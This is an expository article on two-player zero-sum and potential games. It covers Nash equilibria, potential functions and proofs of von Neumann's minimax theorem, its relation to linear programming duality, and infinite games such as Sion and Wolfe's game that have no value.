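# Two-player zero-sum games and their relation to potential games under payoff transformations

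## What are zero-sum games and potential games?

Zero-sum games and potential games are two classes in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. In a potential game, whenever any one player alone switches strategy, a single function shared by all players rises or falls by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about zero-sum games in 1928, and his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern based much of game theory on them. Potential games came out of work by Robert Rosenthal in 1973 and by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley in 1996.

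### Payoffs and equilibria

A strategic game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome, and it need not be money. In *A Primer on Strategic Games*, Apt (2011) sets out the usual assumptions that the players choose at the same time, that each wants as high a payoff as possible, and that everyone knows the game and that the others are rational too.

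A two-player game can be written as a table called the payoff matrix. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column, and the cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's. In Matching Pennies, each player hides a coin with heads or tails up, and then both show their coins. If the coins match, the row player wins a dollar from the column player. If they differ, the column player wins a dollar from the row player.

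| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the Coordination game, both players want to make the same choice and do not care which. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right.

| Coordination | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. Coordination has two such cells, (Left, Left) and (Right, Right), while Matching Pennies has none. If both coins show heads, the column player gains by switching to tails. The row player then gains by switching to tails, the column player by switching back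 to heads, and the row player by switching back to heads, which returns them to where they started.

The way out is to let players randomise. A pure strategy is one of the listed choices, and a mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over them. Each player then cares about the expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs in the cells, weighted by how likely each cell is. If the row player shows heads with probability *p* and the column player with probability *q*, the row player's expected payoff in Matching Pennies works out at

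(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1),

and the column player's is the negative of that. Suppose *q* is above one half. The row player's best response is then always to show heads, but the column player's best response to constant heads is constant tails, which contradicts the supposition. The same thing goes wrong if *q* is below one half. At *q* = ½ the row player is indifferent, and only *p* = ½ leaves the column player indifferent in turn. So the one equilibrium of Matching Pennies has both players tossing their coins fairly, with an expected payoff of 0 each.

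In Coordination, the row player expects *q* from Left and 1 − *q* from Right, where *q* is now the probability that the column player goes left. Besides the two pure equilibria there is a third, at *p* = *q* = ½, where the players meet half the time and each expects ½. Both would do better at either pure equilibrium, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best responses to it, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some combination belongs to its own set. He also observed that any two equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs (the row player's is the value of the game).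 This can fail in other games, such as the Coordination example above, where the payoffs are 1 at two equilibria and ½ at the third.

### Dominated strategies

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against every choice the opponent might make. A player can therefore discard a strictly dominated strategy without guessing what the opponent will do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect, and defecting strictly dominates cooperating.

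| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives the row player 3 rather than 2 if the column player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player. Rational players therefore both defect, although both would prefer (Cooperate, Cooperate).

In larger games the removal may take several rounds, because a strategy can become dominated only after others have gone. The game below follows an example of Apt's, with larger numbers:

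| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6, 0 | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |
| C | 4, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| B | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates B, and M strictly dominates R. T does not strictly dominate C at first, because the two tie at 2 in column R. Once R is eliminated, T strictly dominates C, so the row player can drop C as well. In the remaining row, T, the column player prefers M to L, leaving only (T, M).

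In a finite game, this procedure preserves every equilibrium and creates no new ones, and the order of removal does not affect what remains. If only one combination of choices is left, it is the game's only equilibrium, and the game is *dominance-solvable*. These results can fail if choices that are not strictly dominated are also removed. Apt adds to Matching Pennies a third choice, Edge, which gives both players −1 whenever either of them picks it. Edge never gives a player more than heads or tails and sometimes gives less, yet (Edge, Edge) is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, since a player facing Edge gets −1 whatever he does. Deleting Edge would therefore remove that equilibrium.

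### Conflict and common interest

A two-player game is zero-sum if the two payoffs add up to zero in every cell. Examples include Matching Pennies and Rock-Paper-Scissors scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. *Game Theory intro*, lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, also covers the wider class of constant-sum games, in which the payoffs in every cell add up to the same number *c*. For example, dividing ten dollars between two people is a constant-sum game with *c* = 10. Subtracting *c* from one player's payoff in every cell produces a zero-sum game without changing either player's incentives, so authors commonly assume that *c* is 0.

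Common-interest games, in which all players always receive the same payoff, are at the other extreme. Coordination is an example. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, describe the two classes as opposite models of social interaction, with common-interest games resembling a joint venture and zero-sum games resembling the division of a pie.

Most games are neither constant-sum nor common-interest. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, is not constant-sum because its payoffs add up to 4 in one cell, 3 in two others and 2 in the last. It is not a common-interest game either, because the players receive different amounts in two of the cells. It does, however, have a potential.

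### Potential games

A two-player game is a potential game if there is a function *P*, with one number for each pair of strategies, such that

- when the row player switches from *s* to *s′* and the column player stays at *t*, the row player's payoff changes by *P*(*s′*, *t*) − *P*(*s*, *t*);
- when the column player switches from *t* to *t′* and the row player stays at *s*, the column player's payoff changes by *P*(*s*, *t′*) − *P*(*s*, *t*).

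With more players, the same condition applies to each of them. The name comes from physics, where a potential is a single function whose slope gives the force at every point. Many authors call these games exact potential games because the function matches gains and losses exactly. This distinguishes them from looser kinds such as weighted potential games, in which the match holds up to a positive factor for each player.

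Every common-interest game is a potential game, because the shared payoff serves as *P*. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, let *P* be the number of players who defect. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains exactly 1, whatever the other does, and *P* also rises by exactly 1. *P* is largest at mutual defection, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation, because the potential measures incentives to switch and not how well off the players are.

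Matching Pennies has no potential. Suppose both players start with heads and take turns switching to improve their payoffs, as in the cycle described earlier. Each of the four switches turns a loss of 1 into a win of 1, a gain of 2 for the player who switches. A potential would have to rise by 2 with each switch, or 8 in total, and still return to its starting value when both players are back at heads, which is impossible.

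Rosenthal reached the idea through what are now called congestion games. Players choose among shared facilities, such as roads, and the cost of each facility depends only on how many people use it. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's cost equals the number of cars on the chosen road. Each driver has a cost of 2 if they share a road and 1 if they do not. Rosenthal's function adds up, for every road, the cost with one car, the cost with two cars and so on up to the number of cars there. It gives 1 + 2 = 3 when the drivers share and 1 + 1 = 2 when they separate. A driver who leaves a shared road lowers their own cost by 1, and the function also falls by 1. Because lower costs count as higher payoffs, the negative of this function is a potential. Rosenthal used the function to prove that congestion games always have an equilibrium in pure strategies. Monderer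 and Shapley, in *Potential Games*, gave the general definition and the name, and showed that every finite potential game has the same form as some congestion game.

Every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium. A finite game has finitely many combinations of strategies, so *P* takes its largest value at one of them. If a player could gain by switching away from that combination, *P* would rise by the amount of the gain, above its largest value, which is impossible. The combination is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium. The proof uses no randomised strategies and no fixed-point theorem.

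The same reasoning shows how players might reach an equilibrium. Every switch that benefits the player who makes it raises *P*, so players who make such switches one at a time never return to an earlier combination and must eventually stop. They stop only where no player can gain by switching alone, which need not be where *P* is highest. If the drivers in the Coordination game got 2 each for meeting on the left and still 1 each for meeting on the right, (Right, Right) would remain an equilibrium, although *P* would be larger at (Left, Left).

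The proof requires the game to be finite. Apt describes a game in which each player names a natural number and receives that number as payoff. With two players, the sum of the two numbers is a potential, but it has no maximum. The game has no equilibrium because each player could always get more by naming a higher number.

### One matrix for two players

A game usually needs one payoff function per player. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth's review for physicists, identifies potential games and zero-sum games as the two classes in which a single function describes every player's incentives. For two players, that function is a matrix *V*. The row player can change only the row, and the column player can change only the column. In a potential game, *V* is the potential, and both players try to increase it. In a zero-sum game, *V* holds the row player's payoffs, so the row player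 tries to increase it and the column player, who receives −*V*, tries to decrease it. The UBC slides remark that a zero-sum game is "in a sense" a one-player game, since one payoff function determines the other. The game still has two players, however, and their goals are opposed.

The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can define either kind of game when one player chooses the row and the other chooses the column. If both players want the largest possible entry, the game is a version of Coordination, a potential game with this matrix as its potential, and its pure equilibria are the two cells containing 1. If the column player instead wants the smallest possible entry, the game is Matching Pennies, which is zero-sum. In a potential game, a pure equilibrium is a cell of the potential matrix whose entry is the largest in both its row and its column. The largest entry of any finite matrix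 meets this condition, so every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the entry must be the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. No cell in this matrix qualifies, because each 1 is the largest entry in its row and each −1 is the smallest in its column. A finite zero-sum game may therefore have only mixed equilibria.

The two games on this matrix differ only in the sign of the column player's payoffs. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The graph structure of two-player games*, treat Matching Pennies and Coordination as the prototypes of zero-sum and potential games. Negating one player's payoffs turns a zero-sum game of any size into a common-interest game, as *Preference graphs* (2025) notes. But common-interest games are only some of the potential games, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows, and a game can have the incentives of a zero-sum game without its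 payoffs summing to zero, as the division of ten dollars shows. Reversing the sign of a player's payoffs also changes what the player wants, whereas subtracting a constant from them does not. How far can changes to the payoffs turn one class into the other?

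## Why do two-player zero-sum games have a minimax solution?

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value if the players may randomise, even a game with no pure equilibrium, such as Matching Pennies. The row player can guarantee receiving at least this value on average, and the column player can guarantee losing no more than it on average. The mixed strategies that guarantee the value are the game's minimax solution.

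### Floors and ceilings

The table below shows what the column player pays the row player in a small zero-sum game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

The lowest payoff in each row is −1, so −1 is the most the row player can guarantee with a pure strategy. This is the max-min, the largest of the row minimums. The column player could lose up to 2 by playing Left but at most 1 by playing Right, so a pure strategy can limit the loss to 1. This is the min-max, the smallest of the column maximums. Between −1 and 1, the result depends on which player better predicts the other's choice.

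The max-min can never be above the min-max. Take any row and any column. The smallest entry in the row is at most the entry where they cross, and that entry is at most the largest in the column. Every floor therefore lies at or below every ceiling, including the highest floor and the lowest ceiling. The argument also works for mixed strategies. Write *p* for the row player's mixed strategy, *q* for the column player's, and *E*(*p*, *q*) for the row player's expected payoff. Then

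min over *q′* of *E*(*p*, *q′*) ≤ *E*(*p*, *q*) ≤ max over *p′* of *E*(*p′*, *q*).

This inequality holds for any table of numbers, whether or not the game is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the column player has a reason to enforce the ceiling, because they gain by holding the row player's payoff down. In Coordination, the column player could also hold the row player to ½ by mixing evenly, but has no reason to, since both players get 1 when they meet.

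### Mixing closes the gap

Suppose the row player picks Top with probability *p*₁. The expected payoff is 2*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₁) = 3*p*₁ − 1 if the column player goes Left, and −*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) = 1 − 2*p*₁ if the column player goes Right. The row player can count only on the smaller of the two. At *p*₁ = ½ they are ½ and 0, so an even mixture guarantees 0, which is better than the −1 guaranteed by always playing Top or always playing Bottom. As *p*₁ rises, the payoff against Left goes up and the payoff against Right goes down, so the smaller one is highest where they are equal, at *p*₁ = 2/5, where both are 1/5.

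The column player's calculation uses the same numbers because the matrix is symmetric. If the column player picks Left with probability *q*₁, Top earns 3*q*₁ − 1 and Bottom earns 1 − 2*q*₁. The larger of these is lowest at *q*₁ = 2/5, where both equal 1/5. The most the row player can guarantee now equals the least the column player can hold them to, so the value of the game is 1/5. Each player puts probability 2/5 on the first strategy and 3/5 on the second.

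The two numbers also correspond to different orders of play, as Aspect and Ewerhart explain in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (2026). The max-min is the row player's payoff if the row player must announce a mixed strategy first and the column player replies knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The min-max is the row player's payoff if the column player announces first. In the running example, a row player who announces a pure choice gets −1, and one who hears the column player's pure choice gets 1. Once the players can mix, announcing the right probabilities does not lower a player's payoff.

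Shapley and Snow showed that the value of a matrix game equals the determinant of some square submatrix divided by the sum of that submatrix's cofactors, a result restated in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018). The cofactor of an entry is the determinant that remains after deleting the entry's row and column, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the entry's position. For a submatrix of a single entry, the divisor is 1. For a two-by-two matrix, the sum of the cofactors is the top left entry minus the top right minus the bottom left plus the bottom right. In the running example, the submatrix is the whole matrix. Its determinant is 2 × 1 − (−1) × (−1) = 1 and its cofactors are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the value is 1/5. The formula does not specify which submatrix to use, and a large matrix has many.

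### The proof by linear programming

Von Neumann's theorem is that the gap closes for every finite matrix:

max over *p* of min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*).

Von Neumann's proof relied on topology, and Jean Ville gave the first elementary one in 1938. Mathematicians still look for simpler proofs. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination* (Voorneveld, 2024) proves the theorem using only a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, which removes one variable at a time. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) simplifies a more general theorem by Fan enough to teach it to advanced undergraduates. The minimax theorem also led to Yao's lemma, which computer scientists use to prove limits on how well randomised algorithms can do in the worst case (*A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction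 from the Assignment Problem to Zero-Sum Games*, 2024).

A common proof goes through linear programming, the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible subject to linear equations and inequalities. Von Stengel (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets it out as follows. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the row player's payoff in row *i* and column *j*, and suppose the column player has chosen *q*. A mixed reply earns the row player a weighted average of what the separate rows earn, which cannot exceed the best of them. The column player's ceiling is therefore the largest row payoff, and finding the lowest ceiling is a linear program:

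minimise *v* subject to *a*ᵢ₁*q*₁ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*q*ₙ ≤ *v* for every row *i*, with *q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ = 1 and no *q*ⱼ negative.

The row player looks for the highest floor in the same way:

maximise *u* subject to *p*₁*a*₁ⱼ + … + *p*ₘ*a*ₘⱼ ≥ *u* for every column *j*, with *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ = 1 and no *p*ᵢ negative.

These programs are duals of each other. The dual of a minimisation program is the problem of finding the best lower bound provable by adding up its constraints with suitable weights. If the constraint for row *i* has weight *p*ᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the right side of the sum is *v*. The left side is an average, with weights *q*ⱼ, of the column totals *p*₁*a*₁ⱼ + … + *p*ₘ*a*ₘⱼ, so it is at least as large as the smallest total, which is the floor *u* that the strategy *p* guarantees. Hence *v* ≥ *u* for every choice of *p* and *q*, and the best bound of this kind is the row player's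 highest floor.

In the running example, the column player's constraints are 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ ≤ *v* and −*q*₁ + *q*₂ ≤ *v*. Adding them with weights 2/5 and 3/5 gives (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/5 ≤ *v*. Since *q*₁ + *q*₂ = 1, *v* is at least 1/5 for every strategy, and *q*₁ = 2/5 achieves *v* = 1/5.

The last step uses the strong duality theorem of linear programming. If a program and its dual each have a feasible solution, meaning one that satisfies all the constraints, then both have optimal solutions with equal values. Both programs here are feasible, because the column player can take any *q* and let *v* be the largest entry of the matrix, and the row player can take any *p* and let *u* be the smallest. So the highest floor equals the lowest ceiling, which proves the minimax theorem. The proof uses the zero-sum property to give both programs the same matrix. In a general game the column player has a separate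 payoff matrix, and the programs for the two players' guarantees are no longer duals.

Strong duality follows from a lemma that Gyula Farkas published in 1902. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, then adding the inequalities with suitable non-negative weights gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. To derive strong duality, von Stengel combines the constraints of the program, the constraints of its dual, and the requirement that their objective values be equal into one system. If that system had no solution, the weights from Farkas's lemma would yield either a pair of feasible solutions that violate the inequality between a program and its dual, or a direction in which one program improves without limit. Both are impossible when the two programs are feasible.

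For calculation there is a shorter form. Adding the same constant to every entry moves the value by that constant and changes no optimal strategy, so one can first make all entries positive. Adding 2 to the running example gives rows (4, 1) and (1, 3). The column player's problem becomes

maximise *x*₁ + *x*₂ subject to 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1 and *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ ≤ 1, with neither variable negative.

The solution is *x*₁ = 2/11 and *x*₂ = 3/11, with total 5/11. Dividing each by the total gives the strategy (2/5, 3/5), and the value of the enlarged game is the reciprocal of the total, 11/5. Subtracting the 2 that was added to the payoffs gives the original game's value, 1/5. The same method works for a matrix of any size, so linear programming software can also solve zero-sum games. Simple learning rules reach the value too, but Daskalakis and Pan found that fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly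 plays a best response to the other's average past play, can be very slow.

### Loomis's proof by induction

Lynn Loomis published a proof in 1946 that does not use duality. It fits in half a page, and von Stengel thinks it belongs in every textbook. Let *v* be the lowest ceiling and *q* a column strategy that achieves it, and let *u* be the highest floor and *p* a row strategy that achieves it. These strategies exist because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a largest and a smallest value. Since *u* ≤ *E*(*p*, *q*) ≤ *v*, it remains to show that *u* = *v*, which the proof does by induction on the number of rows plus the number of columns.

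1. In a game with one row and one column, *u* and *v* both equal the only entry.
2. In a larger game, suppose the theorem holds for all smaller ones. If every row earns exactly *v* against *q*, and every column costs exactly *u* against *p*, then *E*(*p*, *q*) equals both *v* and *u*, and the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, some row earns less than *v* against *q*, or some column costs more than *u* against *p*. Suppose it is a row, and call it *k*. (For a column, exchange the players and reverse the signs.) Some other row must earn exactly *v*, or *v* would not be the ceiling. Deleting row *k* therefore leaves a game with at least one row.
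4. The smaller game has a value *w*, by assumption, and the column player has a strategy *r* that holds every remaining row to at most *w*. The row player can guarantee *w* in the full game as well, by never playing row *k*, so *w* ≤ *u*.
5. Suppose *w* were less than *v*. Let the column player use *q* with probability 1 − *ε* and *r* with a small probability *ε*. Each remaining row then earns at most (1 − *ε*)*v* + *εw*, which is less than *v*. Row *k* earned less than *v* against *q* alone, and still does if *ε* is small enough. The mixture would hold every row below *v*, although *v* is the lowest possible ceiling.
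6. So *w* = *v*. Since *w* ≤ *u* ≤ *v*, it follows that *u* = *v*.

We can illustrate the deletion by adding a third row to the running example, with a payoff of 0 in both columns. Against the column player's mixture of 2/5 and 3/5, this row gives 0, while the others give 1/5. Removing it leaves the value at 1/5.

We can exchange the players in step 3 because the game is zero-sum. Both players' payoffs come from the same matrix with opposite signs, so an argument about a wasteful row becomes an argument about a wasteful column. Step 4 also relies on the zero-sum property, because removing one of the row player's options cannot hurt a column player who wants to keep the row player's payoff low.

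Loomis showed that for any two matrices *A* and *B* of the same size, with all entries of *B* positive, there are a number *v* and mixed strategies *p* and *q* such that *Aq* ≤ *vBq* in every row and *pA* ≥ *vpB* in every column. If all entries of *B* are 1, this is von Neumann's theorem. Loomis's theorem is hardly more general, because it follows from applying von Neumann's theorem to the matrices *A* − *αB*. The value of the game *A* − *αB* changes continuously with *α* and is negative for large *α* and positive for very negative *α*, so it is zero for some *α*, which is Loomis's *v*.

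### Minimax solutions and Nash equilibria

Nash observed that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoffs. This is because the equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies, as stated in the preliminaries of *A canonical game* (Brooks and Reny, 2023).

If *p* guarantees the row player at least the value *v*, and *q* holds the payment to at most *v*, then *E*(*p*, *q*) is exactly *v*. No strategy earns the row player more than *v* against *q*, so *p* is a best response to *q*. The column player wants the payment as low as possible, and no strategy brings it below *v* against *p*, so *q* is a best response to *p* and the pair is an equilibrium.

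Suppose that (*p*, *q*) is an equilibrium with expected payment *w*. The row player cannot get more than *w* against *q*, so *q* sets a ceiling of *w*. The column player cannot gain by switching, which in a zero-sum game means that no column brings the payment below *w* against *p*, so *p* sets a floor of *w*. No floor is higher than any ceiling, so *w* must be both the highest floor and the lowest ceiling. Hence *w* = *v*, and both strategies are minimax strategies.

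This second half can fail in other games. At (Left, Left) in Coordination, the column player cannot gain by switching, but a switch would cut the row player's payoff from 1 to 0. Left is part of an equilibrium but guarantees the row player only 0. In a zero-sum game, the second half can be proved without the minimax theorem, so it gives another way to prove that theorem. Nash's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, and the equilibrium strategies put an equal floor and ceiling on the row player's payoff. This argument relies on the fixed-point theorem behind Nash's proof.

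Equilibria of a zero-sum game are therefore interchangeable. If (*p*, *q*) and (*p′*, *q′*) are both equilibria, then *p* and *p′* each guarantee the value, and so do *q* and *q′* for the other player. The pairs (*p*, *q′*) and (*p′*, *q*) are then equilibria too, with the same payoff. Two players who each have a minimax strategy need not agree on which equilibrium to play. In Coordination they would have to agree, because (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) are equilibria but (Left, Right) gives both players 0.

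The equilibria also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. A row strategy is optimal if it gives the row player a payoff of at least *v* against every column. If two strategies meet this condition, so does any weighted average of them, and the same is true of the column player's optimal strategies. Since any optimal row strategy forms an equilibrium with any optimal column strategy, the set of equilibria is convex.

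Von Stengel has a small game with many equilibria:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The value is 1. The row player must mix evenly, since otherwise the column player could lose less than 1 by playing M or R. The column player can play L every time, split evenly between M and R, or mix these two plans in any proportion. The equilibria form a line segment, and the payoff is 1 everywhere on it. In Coordination, by contrast, the point a quarter of the way from one pure equilibrium to the other is not an equilibrium. If the column player goes left with probability ¼, the row player does better by always going right. With three or more players, convexity and interchangeability can fail even if all payoffs add up to zero.

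### From games back to linear programs

The minimax theorem can be proved with linear programming, and deriving linear programming duality from the minimax theorem has a longer history. In October 1947 George Dantzig described linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that the duality theorem and his minimax theorem were equivalent. In 1951 Dantzig published a way to turn any linear program into a zero-sum game. His argument had a gap, but textbooks treated the equivalence as settled for about sixty years.

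Take the program of maximising *c·x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* with *x* non-negative. Its dual is to minimise *b·y* subject to *A*ᵀ*y* ≥ *c* with *y* non-negative, where *A*ᵀ is *A* with rows and columns exchanged. Dantzig arranged the data in a square payoff matrix, shown here in blocks:

| | *y* | *x* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 0 | *A* | −*b* |
| *x* | −*A*ᵀ | 0 | *c* |
| *t* | *b*ᵀ | −*c*ᵀ | 0 |

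The game looks the same from both sides, so its value is 0. An optimal strategy consists of probabilities *y*, *x* and *t* for the three groups of choices, and because it concedes nothing, it satisfies

*Ax* ≤ *tb*, *A*ᵀ*y* ≥ *tc* and *b·y* ≤ *c·x*.

If *t* is positive, dividing by *t* turns *x* and *y* into feasible solutions of the program and its dual. The third inequality then makes both optimal, because the dual's objective is never below the program's. If *b·y* is less than *c·x*, then *t* is 0 and at least one of the two programs has no feasible solution. It is also possible that *t* = 0 and *b·y* = *c·x*, in which case the strategy neither gives optimal solutions nor shows that either program is infeasible.

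An example of von Stengel's is the program of maximising *x*₂ subject to *x*₂ ≤ 1, with a second variable *x*₁ that does nothing. Dantzig's game for it is:

| | *y* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| *x*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *t* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Without *x*₁, this game is Rock-Paper-Scissors. Playing *y*, *x*₂ and *t* with probability 1/3 each is optimal, and dividing by *t* gives *x*₂ = 1 and *y* = 1, which solve the program and its dual. But *x*₁ always draws, so always playing it also guarantees the value of 0. That strategy has *t* = 0 and gives no information about the program. Changing the program slightly does not help in general, because if the objective also rewards *x*₁, however little, the objective can grow without limit and the program no longer has a solution.

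Dantzig pointed out the exceptional case in 1951 and again in his 1963 book. Later authors usually dealt with it by citing a version of Farkas's lemma, which ensures that some optimal strategy is informative. Adler (2013), in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*, objected that this is close to a tautology, since Farkas's lemma already proves strong duality without any game. Von Stengel strengthened the objection by showing that the assumption needed to cover the exceptional case amounts to a lemma of Albert Tucker's, which proves Farkas's lemma even when applied only to Dantzig's games.

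Adler repaired the reduction in two ways. The first adds a constraint that limits the sum of the variables to a number large enough that at least one solution remains if any exist. The resulting game always has an informative answer, but Adler could compute a suitable limit efficiently only when the program's coefficients are rational or, more generally, algebraic numbers. The second solves a series of games and works for all real coefficients. An uninformative strategy yields a combination of variables, and adding any amount of this combination to a solution still satisfies the equations. Those variables therefore no longer need a non-negativity constraint, so the method eliminates them and starts again with a smaller problem. The number of rounds is at most the number of variables. In a separate argument, Adler derived strong duality from the minimax theorem through a chain of older results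 by Ville, Tucker and Farkas.

Adler's proof that his single game solves the program assumes strong duality, so Brooks and Reny looked for a game from which the duality theorem would follow directly, just as the minimax theorem follows from the column player's program. In their game, the column player tries to present a pair of optimal solutions and the row player tries to prove that none exists. Every equilibrium contains either such a pair or a direction in which a feasible program would improve without limit. The minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, so one of the two must exist, which proves strong duality. The proof uses nothing beyond the definition of linearly independent vectors, and it also works when all the numbers are rational.

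Von Stengel instead kept Dantzig's game and added one row, with payoff 1 against every *y* and *x* choice and −*M* against *t*, where *M* is a large number. In the example, a column player who always plays *x*₁ now loses 1 whenever the row player picks the new row, so the column player has to put some probability on *t*. With *M* = 3, the mixture of 1/3 each still loses nothing. In general, the value of the enlarged game is 0 exactly when both programs are feasible, and an optimal strategy then contains their solutions. If the value is positive, the row player's optimal strategy contains a proof that at least one program is infeasible. *M* can be enormous for a large program, but its number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the data. Brooks and Reny multiplied all of *A* by a large number and filled in many of Dantzig's zeros, whereas von Stengel put the large number in one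 cell.

The equivalence weakens beyond linear programs. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (Dimou, 2023) studies conic programs, which replace the requirement that variables be non-negative with membership in a more general cone. Strong duality still proves the minimax theorem for the corresponding games, but the minimax theorem does not always imply strong duality. The exception can occur only when the value of the game is 0 and neither program has a strictly feasible solution. The optimal values of the program and its dual can then differ. Dimou gives an example, so the full equivalence does not hold.

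### Games without a value

All the proofs above use the fact that each player has finitely many pure strategies. In 1945, Abraham Wald described an infinite game for which the minimax theorem fails. Two players each name a positive integer, and whoever names the higher one wins 1 from the other. Any mixed strategy gives very large numbers very little probability, so an opponent can name a number high enough to win almost always. The row player can therefore guarantee nothing better than −1, and the column player cannot hold the payment below 1. This gap is as large with mixed strategies as with pure ones.

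In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe found a game without a value in which both players choose numbers from 0 to 1, inclusive, rather than from the unbounded set of integers. The maximiser picks *x*, the minimiser picks *y*, and the payoff to the maximiser is as follows.

| Choices | Payoff |
|---|---|
| *y* < *x*, or *y* > *x* + ½ | 1 |
| *y* = *x*, or *y* = *x* + ½ | 0 |
| *x* < *y* < *x* + ½ | −1 |

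The maximiser can guarantee an average payoff of 1/3 by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability. Against *y* = ¼, for example, the maximiser loses with 0 and wins with ½ and 1, averaging 1/3. The other values of *y* also give 1/3, except *y* = 0, which gives 2/3. The minimiser can keep the average payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing ¼ with probability 1/7, ½ with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither player can guarantee a better result, so the two guarantees differ by 2/21.

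Each player would like to be as close as possible to ½ while staying below it, but there is no largest number below ½. Aspect and Ewerhart point out that the game is not artificial, since it is a version, with a head start for one side, of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their forces between battlefields. The lack of a value does depend on the number ½ in the payoff rule. If that number is replaced by one between ½ and 1, the game has a value of 1/3, and if it is replaced by one between 1/3 and ½, the value is ½.

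An *ε*-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than *ε* by switching. A two-player zero-sum game has a value if and only if it has an *ε*-equilibrium for every positive *ε*, a result that Aspect and Ewerhart credit to Tijs. A game without a value therefore has no *ε*-equilibrium when *ε* is small enough.

Every finite version of the game has a value, by von Neumann's theorem, so Aspect and Ewerhart looked for a value for the original game by letting the players choose from finer and finer grids. They found that the answer depends on the approximation. If the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps, at least four, the value is always 2/5, which lies between 1/3 and 3/7. With an odd number of steps, no two grid points are exactly ½ apart, and there are several reasonable ways to adapt the payoff rule. The unchanged rule gives a value of 3/7,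 while three adjusted versions give 2/5, 1/3 and ½, the last of which is more than the maximiser can force in the original game.

Ville proved in 1938 that games on the unit square have a value if the payoff is continuous, and Irving Glicksberg extended this in 1952 to all compact sets of strategies, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded ones. The theorem does not cover Wald's game, because the integers are not bounded, or Sion and Wolfe's, because the payoff jumps where *y* = *x* and where *y* = *x* + ½. For zero-sum games, continuity can be weakened to semicontinuity, which means that the payoff jumps only upwards or only downwards at its boundaries. Sion and Wolfe's payoff is not semicontinuous, because the payoff on the boundary, 0, lies between the payoffs on the two sides, 1 and −1. If the maximiser wins all the boundary cases, *x* = 1 always wins and the value is 1. If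 the minimiser wins them all, the value is 0, with the maximiser mixing evenly between 0 and 1 and the minimiser between ½ and 1.

Sion's 1958 theorem gives conditions under which the players need not randomise. Both sets of choices must be convex, and at least one must be compact. For each fixed choice of the minimiser, the maximiser's choices that give a payoff of at least a given amount must form a closed convex set. For each fixed choice of the maximiser, the same must hold for the minimiser's choices that give a payoff of at most a given amount. Von Neumann's theorem is a special case, because the set of mixed strategies is convex and compact and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities.

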